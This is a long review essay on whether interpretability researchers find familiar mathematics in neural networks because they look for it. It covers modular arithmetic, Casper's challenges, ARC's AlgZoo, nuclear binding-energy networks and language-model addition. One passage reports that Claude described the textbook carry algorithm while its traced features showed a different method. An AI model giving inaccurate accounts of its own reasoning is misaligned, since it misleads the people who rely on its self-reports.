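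Networks trained on modular multiplication provide a close parallel, because discrete logarithms turn the task into addition. The network receives the numbers as unrelated symbols, so there is no fact about whether it "really" multiplies or adds. Researchers can use either name for the task, but that choice doesn't affect how the network represents the numbers. Sorting the numbers by logarithm might have revealed no simple pattern in the embeddings.

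An objection by Caitlin Mace and Adina Roskies is closer to the worry about confirmation bias. They point out that experimenters find meaningful brain signals by looking for activity that correlates with a variable they have already chosen, such as the moment a cue appears. In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan agrees that theorists have to look for some such variable. A method like this tends to miss whatever nobody thought to look for, which is how people overlooked the logarithms. It can also find chance correlations if someone tries enough variables, although testing on new data should expose those.

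Some evidence of structure in networks does not depend on a researcher's choice of variable. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that a network has a form of understanding when it stops relying on memorised facts and finds a compact circuit that connects them. They cite work on grokking in which measures of a network's internal complexity fell as it began to answer unseen questions correctly. Researchers can measure that fall without a theory of what the network is doing. The fall supports the view that something simpler has replaced the memorised answers, but does not show whether it is the Clock algorithm, the Pizza algorithm or a procedure that has no name.

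### The older argument about physics

The physicist Eugene Wigner raised a similar question about the universe in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences* (1960). He asked why mathematical concepts so often describe nature accurately when mathematicians had invented many of them for their beauty, and he thought there was no rational explanation.

Wigner also raised the possibility that the success was partly an illusion. A student had asked him how physicists could know that a completely different theory would not explain just as much, given that they test their theories on a rather narrow selection of data. Wigner admitted that they had no definite evidence against this. He also considered the charge that a physicist is "a somewhat irresponsible person" who sees a connection resembling one from mathematics and assumes they are the same because he knows no other.

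Physicists have certainly been selective about what they study. Wigner writes that the most important step in Galileo's work on falling bodies was to restrict it to fairly heavy ones, for which air resistance matters little. Skilled experimenters look for phenomena that depend on only a few conditions. Even the best laws cover a small part of what people know about the world. For example, the law of gravitation can be used to predict how the Moon will move from where it is now, but it doesn't explain why the Moon exists.

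Twenty years later, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics* (1980), the mathematician Richard Hamming tried to explain what Wigner had left as a mystery. One of his partial answers was that people see what they look for. He illustrated it with a joke about fishermen who examine their catch and conclude that the sea has a minimum size of fish, when that minimum depends on their net. Another was that science answers comparatively few problems, so its record of success is weak evidence about the many questions it does not address. Hamming thought that even together, his answers left the question "essentially unanswered".

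For trained networks, the argument from selection could go like this:

1. Researchers can recognise a procedure in a network only if they have concepts for describing it, or can build them from concepts they have.
2. They choose tasks and tools, and decide what is worth publishing, partly according to whether they expect to recognise something or have done so.
3. Published explanations would therefore mostly use familiar mathematics even if most trained networks worked in ways that familiar mathematics does not describe.
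4. So the familiarity of the published explanations is poor evidence about how most trained networks work.

There is good evidence for the second premise's claim about task choice, because several researchers have said they chose tasks this way. Its claim about publication is plausible, but nobody has measured it. The first premise is close to a truism, and how much it restricts researchers depends on how far they can extend their concepts. The Pizza algorithm suggests that they can extend old concepts quite far.

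The argument succeeds, but it only removes one reason to be confident that networks nobody has examined can be described. It does not show that most networks are indescribable.

### Predictions that selection cannot explain

Wigner answered the charge of irresponsibility by arguing that mathematics chosen to fit a few observations has gone on to fit many others. Newton could check his law of gravitation only to within about 4%, but it later proved accurate to less than a ten-thousandth of a per cent. Hamming also cites James Clerk Maxwell, who added a term to his equations for electricity and magnetism, partly for symmetry. The equations then predicted radio waves, which Heinrich Hertz later found.

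Wigner's most instructive example comes from quantum mechanics. Max Born noticed that Werner Heisenberg's rules of calculation were the rules for multiplying matrices, which mathematicians had worked out long before. The resulting theory gave correct results for the hydrogen atom. Wigner considered this satisfactory but unsurprising, because Heisenberg had derived his rules from problems that included the older theory of hydrogen. He was surprised that the matrix theory also worked for helium. Heisenberg's original rules had no meaning for helium, because its two electrons do not move in the regular way those rules assumed. Yet the matrix theory's value for the atom's lowest energy agreed with experiment to about one part in ten million.

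Choosing observations that fit a formula cannot make later observations fit it. People may remember successful predictions better than failures, and Hamming concedes that laws do not always hold beyond the data they were based on. But a match to one part in ten million is very hard to get by luck.

Finding the Clock's waves in another network trained on modular addition is worth doing, but the mathematics came from that kind of network. It is like applying matrix mechanics to hydrogen. A test comparable to helium would be a task on which the original formula has no meaning but a more general version of the same mathematics still makes a definite prediction.

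Permutations have no angles to add, but group representations extend the idea of rotation to them. Jeong and colleagues used these representations to predict correctly where the embeddings of untrained networks would end up. The prediction that the neurons would multiply representation matrices has fared much worse. Group theory has therefore passed a predictive test as a description of what the networks represent, but not yet of how they calculate.

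Even the successful prediction is less impressive than the helium one in one respect, because researchers generated the permutation networks' training data from a group's multiplication table, whereas helium was not made from matrices. Any network that learned the table had to contain some trace of group theory. A harder test would use a network whose training data did not come from the mathematics in question. Before looking at the weights, the researcher would write down a numerical prediction and the prediction from a rival account, and would then report the result either way.

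Successful predictions also don't show that a theory is the only one possible. Wigner compares physicists to someone with a bunch of keys who opens each door on the first or second try, and begins to doubt that each door has only one key. His example is the free-electron theory of metals, which physicists regard as a crude approximation, yet it describes many properties of metals and insulators remarkably well, including one property that the better theory had never properly explained.

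### When several explanations fit the same network

Researchers have recently turned Wigner's doubt about the keys into a technical question about networks. Sometimes two explanations of a network imply different results for the same intervention, so at most one of them is right, and a researcher's expectations could lead to the wrong choice. In other cases, such as the OR and AND descriptions of Shagrir's gate, both explanations imply the same results for every possible intervention, and choosing between them is a matter of convenience.

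In 2025 Méloux and colleagues examined networks small enough to search exhaustively. They found that several circuits could each reproduce one network's behaviour, that a single circuit could have several interpretations, and that several algorithms could be matched to the same network. A researcher who starts with a favourite algorithm and stops once it matches the network would therefore miss others that match equally well, which is a form of confirmation bias. Some of the competing explanations might still fail a stricter test than the ones used to find them, so the result does not show that they are all equally true.

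Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to avoid the problem by asking only whether two networks use the same algorithm, without saying what it is. They make altered copies of each network by changing parts that don't affect how it does the task. They check whether a network's internal activity resembles that of its own copies more than that of the other network. The score is 0 if it always does and 1 if it does so half the time, in which case the networks count as equivalent.

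The two researchers tested the method on networks whose algorithms they knew. Each network had to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The researchers wrote six algorithms by hand, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, and built 100 networks for each. All 600 were at least 96% accurate. Networks with the same algorithm scored high, while the average score between sorting and counting networks was 0.01. The average among the four sorting algorithms was 0.43, which seems reasonable, because sorting upwards and sorting downwards can count as the same algorithm or as different ones, depending on how much detail one cares about.

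Sun and Toneva also compared language models on the indirect-object task. Earlier teams had reported one circuit for this task in two sizes of GPT-2 and a different one in the Pythia family of models. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why.

The method does not require a name for the algorithm, so a researcher's favourite mathematics cannot directly influence the score. That makes it a promising check on confirmation bias, for example in disputes about whether two networks both use the Pizza algorithm. But it still depends partly on earlier interpretations, because the researchers made the copies of the language models by altering components that previous studies had placed outside the circuit. Any mistakes in those studies would carry over. Middling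 scores are also hard to interpret. Comparing GPT-2 predicting ordinary text with GPT-2 naming parts of speech gave a score of 0.48, slightly higher than the score for two ways of sorting a list.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, ask what any finite set of experiments can establish about how a network computes. They describe two small networks, one with loops and one without, whose outputs follow the same probabilities for every input at a given delay. No number of input–output tests at that delay could tell them apart, but recording a single internal unit would typically give odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right one after about 17 trials. The example makes precise the mechanists' objection that naming the function a network computes does not establish its mechanism. It also shows that a small amount of internal recording can sometimes identify the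 mechanism.

The team then trained 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, to track whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even (the parity). All 30 were 100% accurate. To find out which units stored the parity, the team copied the activity of a set of units from a run on one sequence into a run on another, and checked whether the output followed the copied parity. They tried every possible set and recorded the smallest one that worked more than 90% of the time. This smallest set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

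These figures show that an exact circuit diagram of one network may be wrong for another that behaves identically. They do not show that the networks used different algorithms, because all 30 could be flipping a stored value at each 1 and spreading that value over different numbers of units. They also provide almost no evidence about confirmation bias, because the team searched exhaustively and the count involved no favourite piece of mathematics.

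The count also depends on the threshold the researcher sets. In five language models that differed only in their random starting points, two attention heads were enough to carry the answer to the indirect-object task. When the team required a success rate above 95%, some of the models needed a third head. Both counts are correct for the same model because they measure slightly different things.

GPT-2 small needed three heads, whereas Wang and colleagues had listed 26 for the same task. These numbers do not conflict, because three heads are enough to carry the final answer from one sentence to another, and the longer list includes the heads that compute the answer.

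## What happens when the answer is hidden or nobody has one?

In 2023 Stephen Casper challenged other researchers to reverse-engineer two networks that he had trained on secret rules. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that looks for ways to predict an AI system's behaviour from its weights, has published networks for a task that a programmer could solve in a few lines of code. ARC's researchers fully understand only the smallest of these networks. Other researchers have looked inside networks trained on data about atomic nuclei, for which nobody has an exact formula.

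### Two networks with secret rules

Casper published each trained network and asked contestants for the rule behind its training labels. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both challenges as a team. They spent about 24 working hours on each, then a couple more days on testing.

The first network classified images of handwritten digits, but its labels were not based on the digit shown. Casper later explained that he had picked one image and measured every other image's distance from it by adding up the pixel-by-pixel differences in brightness. He labeled images 1 if they were very close to it or very far from it, and 0 if they were in between. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that the network's second-to-last layer contained detectors for Casper's hidden image and "anti-detectors" for images very unlike it. The network output 1 if either kind responded, and 0 otherwise.

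They supported this account with causal scrubbing, a test that swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the account implies the swap should not matter. Casper found this the most compelling evidence in the solution and considered the result a clear win for mechanistic interpretability.

However, Casper had given contestants a hint by showing them the hidden image. One person then found the rule just by trying inputs, without looking inside the network. Casper regretted the hint, though he was confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without it. The hint weakens the case as a test of whether people can discover an unknown rule. It matters less for Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's account of the mechanism, because it did not show how the network made its comparison.

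The second network was a one-layer transformer that sorted pairs of whole numbers, *x* and *y*, into two classes. Both numbers ran from 0 to 112, as in the network that adds modulo 113. Casper's rule was:

1. Start with a score of 0.
2. Add 3 if *x*² is less than 200√*y*.
3. Subtract 2 if *y*² is less than 600√*x*.
4. Calculate *x* to the power 1.5, drop everything after the decimal point, take the remainder on division by 8 and subtract 5. Add the result to the score.
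5. If *x* + *y* is less than 133 and the score is below −3, add 5.5.
6. The label is 0 if the score is negative, and 1 otherwise.

For the pair (4, 20), steps 2 to 4 give 3 − 2 − 5 = −4. Step 5 raises this to 1.5, so the label is 1. For (5, 20), they give 3 − 2 − 2 = −1. Step 5 doesn't apply, so the label is 0.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found no sign of this arithmetic in the network, although the network gave the right label for 98.6% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It was still right for 92.7% after they fixed its attention layer to always mix the two inputs in the same proportions. In this simplified version, every value of *x* and every value of *y* contributes a fixed amount to each of two totals, and the network outputs 1 if both totals pass a threshold. The embeddings had in effect memorised a compressed version of the whole table. The full network kept about 94% of its performance when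 they scrambled everything in it that their account treated as irrelevant.

They argued that nobody could recover the rule from the weights because the network had not learned it. It had memorised its training examples and labelled most other pairs correctly by guessing from nearby examples (interpolation).

### Why Casper called it a counterexample

Casper accepted the argument and thought that work on hand-picked tasks had encouraged the idea that networks are "doing program induction", or finding a program that generates their training examples. The modular addition network seems to have done something like this. If most networks interpolate instead, researchers who look for clean programs inside them are looking for the wrong thing. Casper also thought the result counted against "microscope AI", the hope that people could learn about the world by studying a network that has learned about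 it. The two people who studied this network understood it well but still couldn't say what rule had produced its data.

One network is enough to show that good performance doesn't require a clean program, but it is little evidence of how common such networks are. Casper's rule was also odd in that it had no mathematical structure a network could benefit from finding, whereas addition modulo 113 has a great deal. Nobody knows whether this network would have found a tidier program with more training, as grokking networks do.

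Casper pointed out that the solution didn't explain why the network made mistakes only near the curved boundaries between the two classes, yet handled the irregular bars produced by step 4 very well. A possible reason is that step 4 depends on *x* alone. The network receives each value of *x* as a separate symbol, so it can store the step's outcome with that symbol. The curves depend on both *x* and *y*, which makes them harder to memorise.

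Another researcher later analysed the same transformer and argued that it does contain a coherent algorithm. For any fixed *x*, the correct labels change at most twice as *y* increases, so each row of the table follows one of six patterns, such as all 1s, or 0s followed by 1s. On this account, the network learns which pattern each row follows and roughly where the labels change. Four hand-picked neurons out of 1,024 reproduced 98.7% of the network's outputs. The attention layer also seemed to do more than Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had thought. With all eight attention heads fixed at their averages, the network's outputs matched the originals 92.9% of the time, and leaving one head free raised this to 97.1%.

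The two accounts probably overlap. If one of the totals rises steadily with *y*, it passes its threshold at a point that depends on *x*, which is what the row patterns describe. But the second researcher could not be sure that either account was right, and Casper remarked on how different they looked. Knowing the rule did not help much, because both sides agreed the network did not calculate its labels the way Casper had.

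Casper's challenges are the closest thing to a controlled test of selection by task, and the outcome was better than he had expected. The analysts gave a substantial explanation of both networks, neither of which they had chosen. But several other people who contacted Casper had got stuck, so the success rate per attempt was much lower than two out of two. Casper also described both as completely toy problems.

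### When does an explanation count as complete?

ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection released in January 2026, contains networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. ARC has spent most of its time on a family that finds the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. Given 4, 9 and 7, for example, the network should pick the third position. A programmer would go through the list, keeping track of the two largest numbers so far and their positions. So the function and an algorithm for it are both known, and the only mathematics needed is comparing numbers.

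ARC sets an unusual standard for explaining such a network. It requires a mechanistic estimate, which is an estimate of the network's accuracy deduced from its weights, without running it on sampled inputs. A bad estimate is easy to make. If a network chooses among ten positions, anyone could guess 10% without looking at its weights. ARC therefore uses two measures of an estimate's quality.

One measure compares the estimate with random sampling, which runs the network on random inputs and counts how often it is right. Both methods get the same amount of computation, and the one with the smaller average squared error wins. Sampling is hard to beat on small networks because each run takes so little computation. The 432-weight network in AlgZoo needs fewer than 3,000 multiplications to process a sequence of ten numbers. A thousand runs therefore take about three million multiplications, which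 a laptop can do easily, and measure the network's accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points.

The other measure, surprise accounting, counts in bits how much an explanation leaves to luck. One bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss, so a coincidence with a 1 in 2,048 chance is worth 11 bits, the same as calling 11 tosses in a row. An analyst adds up the surprise of every fact about the weights that the explanation relies on, plus whatever is still surprising about the network's accuracy once those facts are known.

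Some surprise is acceptable because training selects weights that work, which makes some coincidences likely. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of selection that went into training it. If the surprise is larger, the explanation has left a coincidence unexplained.

### The smallest networks

The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has ten weights and two neurons. It receives two numbers and has to pick the position of the second-largest, which is the smaller of the two. ARC built a version by hand that always gets this right. After it has read both numbers, one neuron holds the second number minus the first, and the other holds the first minus the second, with negative results replaced by zero. For the inputs 3 and 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0, which produces logits of 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first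 position.

The trained network does nearly the same thing. Its two inputs can be plotted as a point on a plane, which divides into six wedges. In each wedge, the difference between the network's two logits is *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁, where *x*₀ and *x*₁ are the inputs and *a*₀ and *a*₁ are positive numbers that depend on the weights. In four of the wedges, knowing which of *a*₀ and *a*₁ is larger is enough to show that the network is always right.

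The other two wedges contain the line on which the inputs are equal, so the network is accurate there only if *a*₀ and *a*₁ are almost the same. They match to about 1 part in 2,048, so the network's mistakes fall in two thin slivers beside the line, which take up about 1/(2π × 2,048) of the plane, or 1 part in 13,000. ARC measured an error rate very close to this. The calculation took a handful of operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

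The surprise comes to about 40 bits. ARC had to check the signs of all ten weights and whether four of them were larger or smaller than 1 in size, which accounts for 14 bits. Checking which of *a*₀ and *a*₁ was larger in four wedges adds another 4, and finding a close match in the other two adds 11 each. ARC writes that 40 bits "plausibly matches" the amount of selection in training, since training probably had to make the two numbers nearly equal. ARC judged this match rather than measuring it, so even the simplest case of full understanding rests partly on an informed guess.

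Checking every wedge works only because there are so few. The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the calculation, and the surprise grows with it. For the next network, which has 32 weights, ARC used approximate symmetries so that one check could cover several regions. The resulting estimates were about as efficient as sampling.

| Weights | Length of sequence | Accuracy | Accuracy of ARC's hand-built version | How well ARC understands the trained network |
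|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 numbers | 99.99% | 100% | Fully |
| 32 | 3 numbers | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less fully |
| 432 | 10 numbers | 95.3% | 99%, using more neurons | Partly |

### The network with 432 weights

The largest network in the table has 16 neurons, and ARC has explained about five of them. To see what the explained neurons do, suppose the network has just read 4, 9 and 7.

- Neuron 2 holds about 9, the largest number before the latest one.
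- Neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number beat that record, which is 0 because 7 is less than 9.
- Neuron 7 holds 2, the amount by which 7 falls short of the record.
- Neuron 6 makes the same comparison but ignores the 9, the number just before the latest. It holds 0 because 7 is the largest of those left.
- Neuron 1 ignores the number before that, the 4. It holds 2, because 9 is still there.

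Neurons 1 and 6 show what the largest number would be if one number were missing, which helps find the second-largest. With 4, 7 and 9, for example, leaving out the 4 or the 7 gives a maximum of 9, but leaving out the 9 gives 7. The maximum that differs from the others is the second-largest number, and the position left out to get it is where the largest number is. ARC's hand-built version uses 22 neurons to calculate all ten of these maxima.

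The trained network has only 16 neurons, so it can't be using exactly that design. The descriptions of the first five neurons are approximate, with larger errors for the more complicated ones. Most of the other 11 have many strong connections, and ARC has not matched them to the parts of its own version. ARC has therefore not been able to use what it knows to estimate the network's accuracy well.

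ARC has challenged other researchers to do so with a method that matches random sampling using the same computing power. Because an estimate for one network could be right by luck, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the method's error over many altered copies. Meeting the challenge would not require full understanding in the sense of surprise accounting, but ARC would still consider it a major breakthrough.

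### Have readers solved it?

Readers began sending in partial explanations soon after ARC posted the challenge. One reader found that four neurons depended almost entirely on the two largest numbers so far and on how long ago the largest had appeared. A formula based on these accounted for about 99% of the variation in the neurons' activity. But the reader only partly understood how the weights produced this pattern, and did not know how the network tracked the position of the second-largest number.

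Martin Keane made the longest attempt. He sorted the neurons into types such as "comparators" and "wave neurons", and found that removing almost any of them badly damaged the network's accuracy. Setting every input except the two largest to zero raised the accuracy to 100%, which suggests that the smaller numbers mostly interfere. In his account, the network's activity moves along a spiral as it processes the sequence, and the last set of weights converts the angle on the spiral into a position. A smaller adjustment indicates whether the largest number came before or after the second largest.

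Jacob Hilton of ARC replied that Keane seemed to be getting close, and asked whether Keane could turn the argument into an estimate of the network's accuracy. That would mean deducing the patterns from the weights, whereas Keane had mostly observed them while the network ran. Keane then worked out which neurons were active at each step for different positions of the two largest numbers. This reduced the calculation to ordinary linear algebra for each case, but did not yet give the estimate Hilton wanted.

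Nobody seems to have met the challenge by 31 August 2026, when *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) still described these networks as uninterpreted. It presented matching the accuracy of sampling as a practical intermediate target that can be surprisingly difficult to reach.

### A stricter standard than most successes have met

The network that adds modulo 113 has more than 400 times as many weights as the 432-weight network, and researchers generally regard reverse-engineering it as a success. But they have not held that work to the same standard, because Nanda and colleagues did not calculate the network's accuracy from its weights. Keane's account of the 432-weight network might look fairly good by the tests they did use. ARC knows of the earlier work on modular addition and groups, and still thinks the field is not close to fully understanding the AlgZoo networks, as ARC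 defines full understanding.

The compact proofs for permutation networks came closer to ARC's standard because they also used an explanation to derive a number. They worked well for many of those networks, so explanations based on familiar mathematics can sometimes pass a demanding test.

ARC's standard can also differ from what most people mean by understanding. Someone might know what every neuron does and still be unable to calculate how often the neurons' small errors add up to a wrong answer, or an algorithm might produce an excellent estimate in a form nobody could follow. ARC accepts this and says "interpretability" may not be the right word for its approach.

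In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied networks with random weights, so they contained no learned algorithm. To estimate a network's average output, the team started with a statistical description of the inputs and calculated how each layer would change it. They tracked the neurons' average activity, how their activity varied together and, for greater precision, how far it departed from a bell curve. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, their best methods were roughly 10 to 100 times as efficient as sampling.

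Such a network has about 330,000 weights, yet ARC can estimate its average output better than it can estimate the accuracy of a trained network with 432 weights, so size alone doesn't explain the difficulty. In a wide random network, the effects of individual weights largely average out. Training coordinates the weights, and a good estimate has to account for that. ARC has since set up a public contest to improve its methods for random networks, because it finds trained ones too hard "even for tiny models". It hopes to adapt the methods to each step of training later.

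The difficulty could mean that no good explanation of the 432-weight network exists, or that one exists and is hard to find. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano considers the first unlikely. He argues that mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained essentially every surprising result of a clean computational experiment, and he expects trained networks to be more complicated but not different in kind. But he gives less than a 50% chance that finding an explanation will be about as easy as training the network was. AlgZoo gives some reason for this caution, since training found the network's weights automatically and people have spent months trying to explain them.

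### Looking for physics in a trained network

Analysts of AlgZoo can calculate the right answer for any input, but nobody can do so for the problem studied in *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024). Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei from their numbers of protons and neutrons. The data covered 3,363 nuclei, with measurements supplemented by estimates. As in modular addition, the networks received each number as a symbol unrelated to the others.

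The most important property was the binding energy, which is the energy needed to pull a nucleus apart. Physicists have had an approximate formula for it since 1935. It has five terms:

- a volume term that grows with the total number of particles;
- a correction for particles at the surface, which have fewer neighbours;
- a correction for the electrical repulsion between protons;
- a penalty for unequal numbers of protons and neutrons;
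- a pairing term that depends on whether each number is odd or even.

The later shell model explains why nuclei are especially stable when they have certain "magic" numbers of protons or neutrons, such as 20, 28, 50 and 82.

Kitouni and colleagues used principal component analysis to reduce each network's embeddings to the few directions in which they varied most. The numbers of protons and neutrons fell along a helix. Stretching the helix shifted the predicted energies up by a roughly constant amount per particle, much as a larger volume term would. Widening it sharpened the curve of the energy penalty for unequal numbers of protons and neutrons. Odd and even numbers also separated, as the pairing term would suggest, and more clearly in networks that did better on unseen nuclei.

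The team then compared activity in the second-to-last layer with a list of terms from nuclear physics. They found close matches for the volume and pairing terms. A third pattern, shaped like a staircase, had no counterpart in the 1935 formula but strongly resembled the shell model's correction for magic numbers. Nobody had given the network any of this physics, so these matches are good evidence that a network can learn features resembling those in human theories.

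This is close to the harder test that Wigner's helium example suggests, because the data came largely from nature and not from the mathematics the researchers hoped to find. But the researchers did not write down predictions beforehand. They searched for the best match between the network's features and a list of known terms, so a feature that no physicist had thought of could not have matched anything. Running the same search on networks that had only memorised their data would help show how impressive the matches are.

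Other choices made familiar structure easier to find. The team used a fixed attention layer partly because it made the embeddings easier to interpret. For their clearest study of the helix, they used a network trained on the output of the 1935 formula itself and fitted the curve to the part that looked most like a helix. Even then, doubling the number of coils had an effect that did not clearly correspond to any term in the formula.

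Principal component analysis can also produce waves from data that contain none, especially when the data change smoothly over time. To address this, Kitouni and colleagues showed that a few components preserved most of the network's accuracy, and that the patterns differed from the artefacts the method typically creates. Keane's spiral needs a similar check, since it also describes activity that changes step by step.

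The helix may have more to do with training than with nuclear physics. When the team trained a network without weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, its accuracy was somewhat comparable, but it arranged the numbers along a continuous curve that was not a helix. The team suggests that weight decay favours curves that wind around zero. The helix is still real, but a physicist would be wrong to treat it as a discovery about nuclei.

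Kitouni and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that they fully described how the network predicts binding energy. In an appendix on the helix, they write that "the full picture is not completely clear yet".

They also tried to extract something new from the network, using formula-searching software to fit expressions to two of its features and combining them into an equation for the binding energy. The equation's typical error was about 4,600 keV, compared with 8,000 keV for the 1935 formula. (The keV is a unit of energy, and heavy nuclei have binding energies of more than a million keV.) The equation contains a sine wave that depends on the numbers of protons and neutrons, and the team acknowledges that it is harder to interpret than the older formula. They had no explanation for the improvement comparable to the one they gave for the features that matched known physics.

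This partly answers Casper's doubt about microscope AI. Studying the network led to a more accurate equation, and searching the original data directly produced a considerably worse equation of the same complexity. But the researchers did not find a concept that explained the better prediction.

### How much did knowing the answer matter?

Knowing what function a network computes is not enough to understand the network. The AlgZoo task is very simple, yet nobody has found a short description of how the neurons in its 432-weight network work together. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn, however, made progress on both of Casper's networks without knowing the function. What the network had learned seems to have mattered more than whether the function was known. One of Casper's networks compared images with a single template and the other stored a compressed table, and both mechanisms are easy to describe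 once found. The 432-weight network spreads its calculation over neurons that do approximately useful things.

These cases can't show how much success depends on a known answer, because the researchers also judged explanations by different standards. Casper accepted an explanation that preserved about 94% of a network's performance. ARC rejects its own partial account because it does not yield a competitive estimate of accuracy, and Kitouni and colleagues relied heavily on resemblance to known terms. A fairer comparison would apply one standard throughout. ARC's challenge would be a good candidate, and researchers could first try it on the modular addition networks they believe they already understand.

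## Do language models use the textbook algorithms found in small networks?

A language model learns to add as a by-product of predicting text, and it can learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Small transformers trained on simplified versions of these skills seemed to use procedures from mathematics textbooks. Researchers have since looked for the same procedures in general language models.

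### A helix of numbers

Many language models read a whole number as one symbol, as the network that adds modulo 113 did. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three of them: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have between six and eight billion parameters. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama got 98% right and GPT-J got 80.5%. They examined GPT-J most closely because its neurons are simpler.

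In GPT-J's representation of single numbers, they found strong waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, and a direction along which the numbers from 0 to 99 lie roughly in a straight line. They combined these into a generalised helix. An ordinary helix is like a spiral staircase, where height gives the size of a number and the position around the staircase repeats. Their generalised helix has one line and four circles, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They chose 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10, so decimal notation influenced the description from the start.

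Researchers tested whether GPT-J uses a helical representation of numbers to add. They ran the model on an addition problem, replaced its activity for the first number with the helix formula's output for a different number, and measured how much the logit of the new answer rose. At the best layer it rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the model's real activity for the different number and 3.09 when they used a polynomial with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. The helix formula worked less well when the model had to multiply by 1.5. It raised the logit by 5.16, compared with 7.86 for the real activity and 6.65 for a general-purpose compression of the same size, so the representation probably contains structure that the helix misses.

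Kantamneni and Tegmark took their hypothesis about how the model adds from Nanda and colleagues' Clock. They propose that attention heads copy the helices for *a* and *b* to the end of the prompt, layers 14 to 18 build a helix for *a* + *b*, and later layers convert it into an answer. When they fitted formulas made of these waves to the inputs of the most important 1% of neurons, the formulas gave about 75% of the performance that the real inputs gave.

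The account has the same gap as the original Clock. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model multiplies waves using the angle-addition identities, but they could not isolate that step. The helix for *a* + *b* shows that the model represents the sum with waves, but the output of a Pizza network also consists of waves in *a* + *b*, so they go too far in calling the helix compelling evidence for the Clock. They acknowledge that the Clock may be one of several methods the models use, and the helix for the sum mattered less in Llama than in the other two models.

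### A collection of narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already reached a different conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, which studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, and Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They argued that these models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", meaning many simple rules that each cover some of the problems.

The researchers started from the neurons instead of a known algorithm. By copying activity between prompts, they found a circuit that accounted for 96% of the smaller Llama's performance at adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, measured on problems it got right. The circuit needed only about 200 neurons in each of the later layers. The researchers plotted how strongly each neuron responded to different pairs of numbers. One neuron responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the logits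 of numbers in that range. Others responded to patterns such as the first number being even. No single rule determines the answer. Instead, many rules each slightly raise the logit of the correct number.

An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule. The standard was fairly loose, since the problems a neuron promoted most had to overlap by only 60% with those the rule covered. The team also removed all the neurons matched to one type of rule at a time. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 points on the problems that rule covered, and by less on other problems.

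The rules were less useful for explaining mistakes. Problems that the model got wrong had more applicable neurons, on average, than problems it got right. The neurons pushed only slightly less towards the right answer when the model was wrong.

Nikankin and colleagues write that interpretability researchers often impose human abstractions on models, and that they did the same when defining their types of rule. Starting without the Clock removed one expectation, but their rules still use familiar mathematics, such as ranges, remainders and even numbers. An analyst who looks for these will tend to find neurons that roughly fit.

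### Three accounts of 36 + 59

Researchers at Anthropic published a third account in 2025, based on the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second network to reproduce the output of the model's neurons using millions of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They traced how the active features influenced each other as the model added 36 and 59. The features were learned in training and people labelled them afterwards, so the analysis did not begin with a hypothesis from small networks.

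The team found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get something near 92. The other uses only the last digits, and a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" promotes answers ending in 5. Combining the paths gives 95. When the researchers suppressed the feature for the final 6, Claude answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. When they suppressed the final 9, it answered 91, though adding 6 to 6 in the last place would have given 92. They gave no overall figure for how much of Claude's addition the two paths explain.

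When researchers asked Claude how it had solved an addition problem, it described the textbook algorithm of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The researchers did not find that algorithm in the features they traced.

The table shows how each account would handle the sum. The entries for the narrow rules are illustrative.

| Account | Size of the answer | Last digit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
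| Clock | On a circle of period 100, 36 is at 129.6° and 59 at 212.4°. They add up to 342°, the position of 95. | On a circle of period 10, they are at 216° and 324°. They add up to 540°, which is the same as 180°, the position of 5. | 95 fits every circle best |
| Narrow rules | Some neurons promote every answer from 90 to 100. | Others promote every odd answer, or every multiple of 5. | 95 gets the most support |
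| Two paths | About 36 plus about 60 is about 92. | 6 plus 9 ends in 5. | 95 fits both |

The accounts overlap considerably. A neuron that responds to even numbers is a rule in one account and a wave of period 2 in another. A neuron that responds to a range of answers can look like the peak of a slow wave. The Anthropic team considered its findings broadly consistent with the narrow-rules account and complementary to the helix account.

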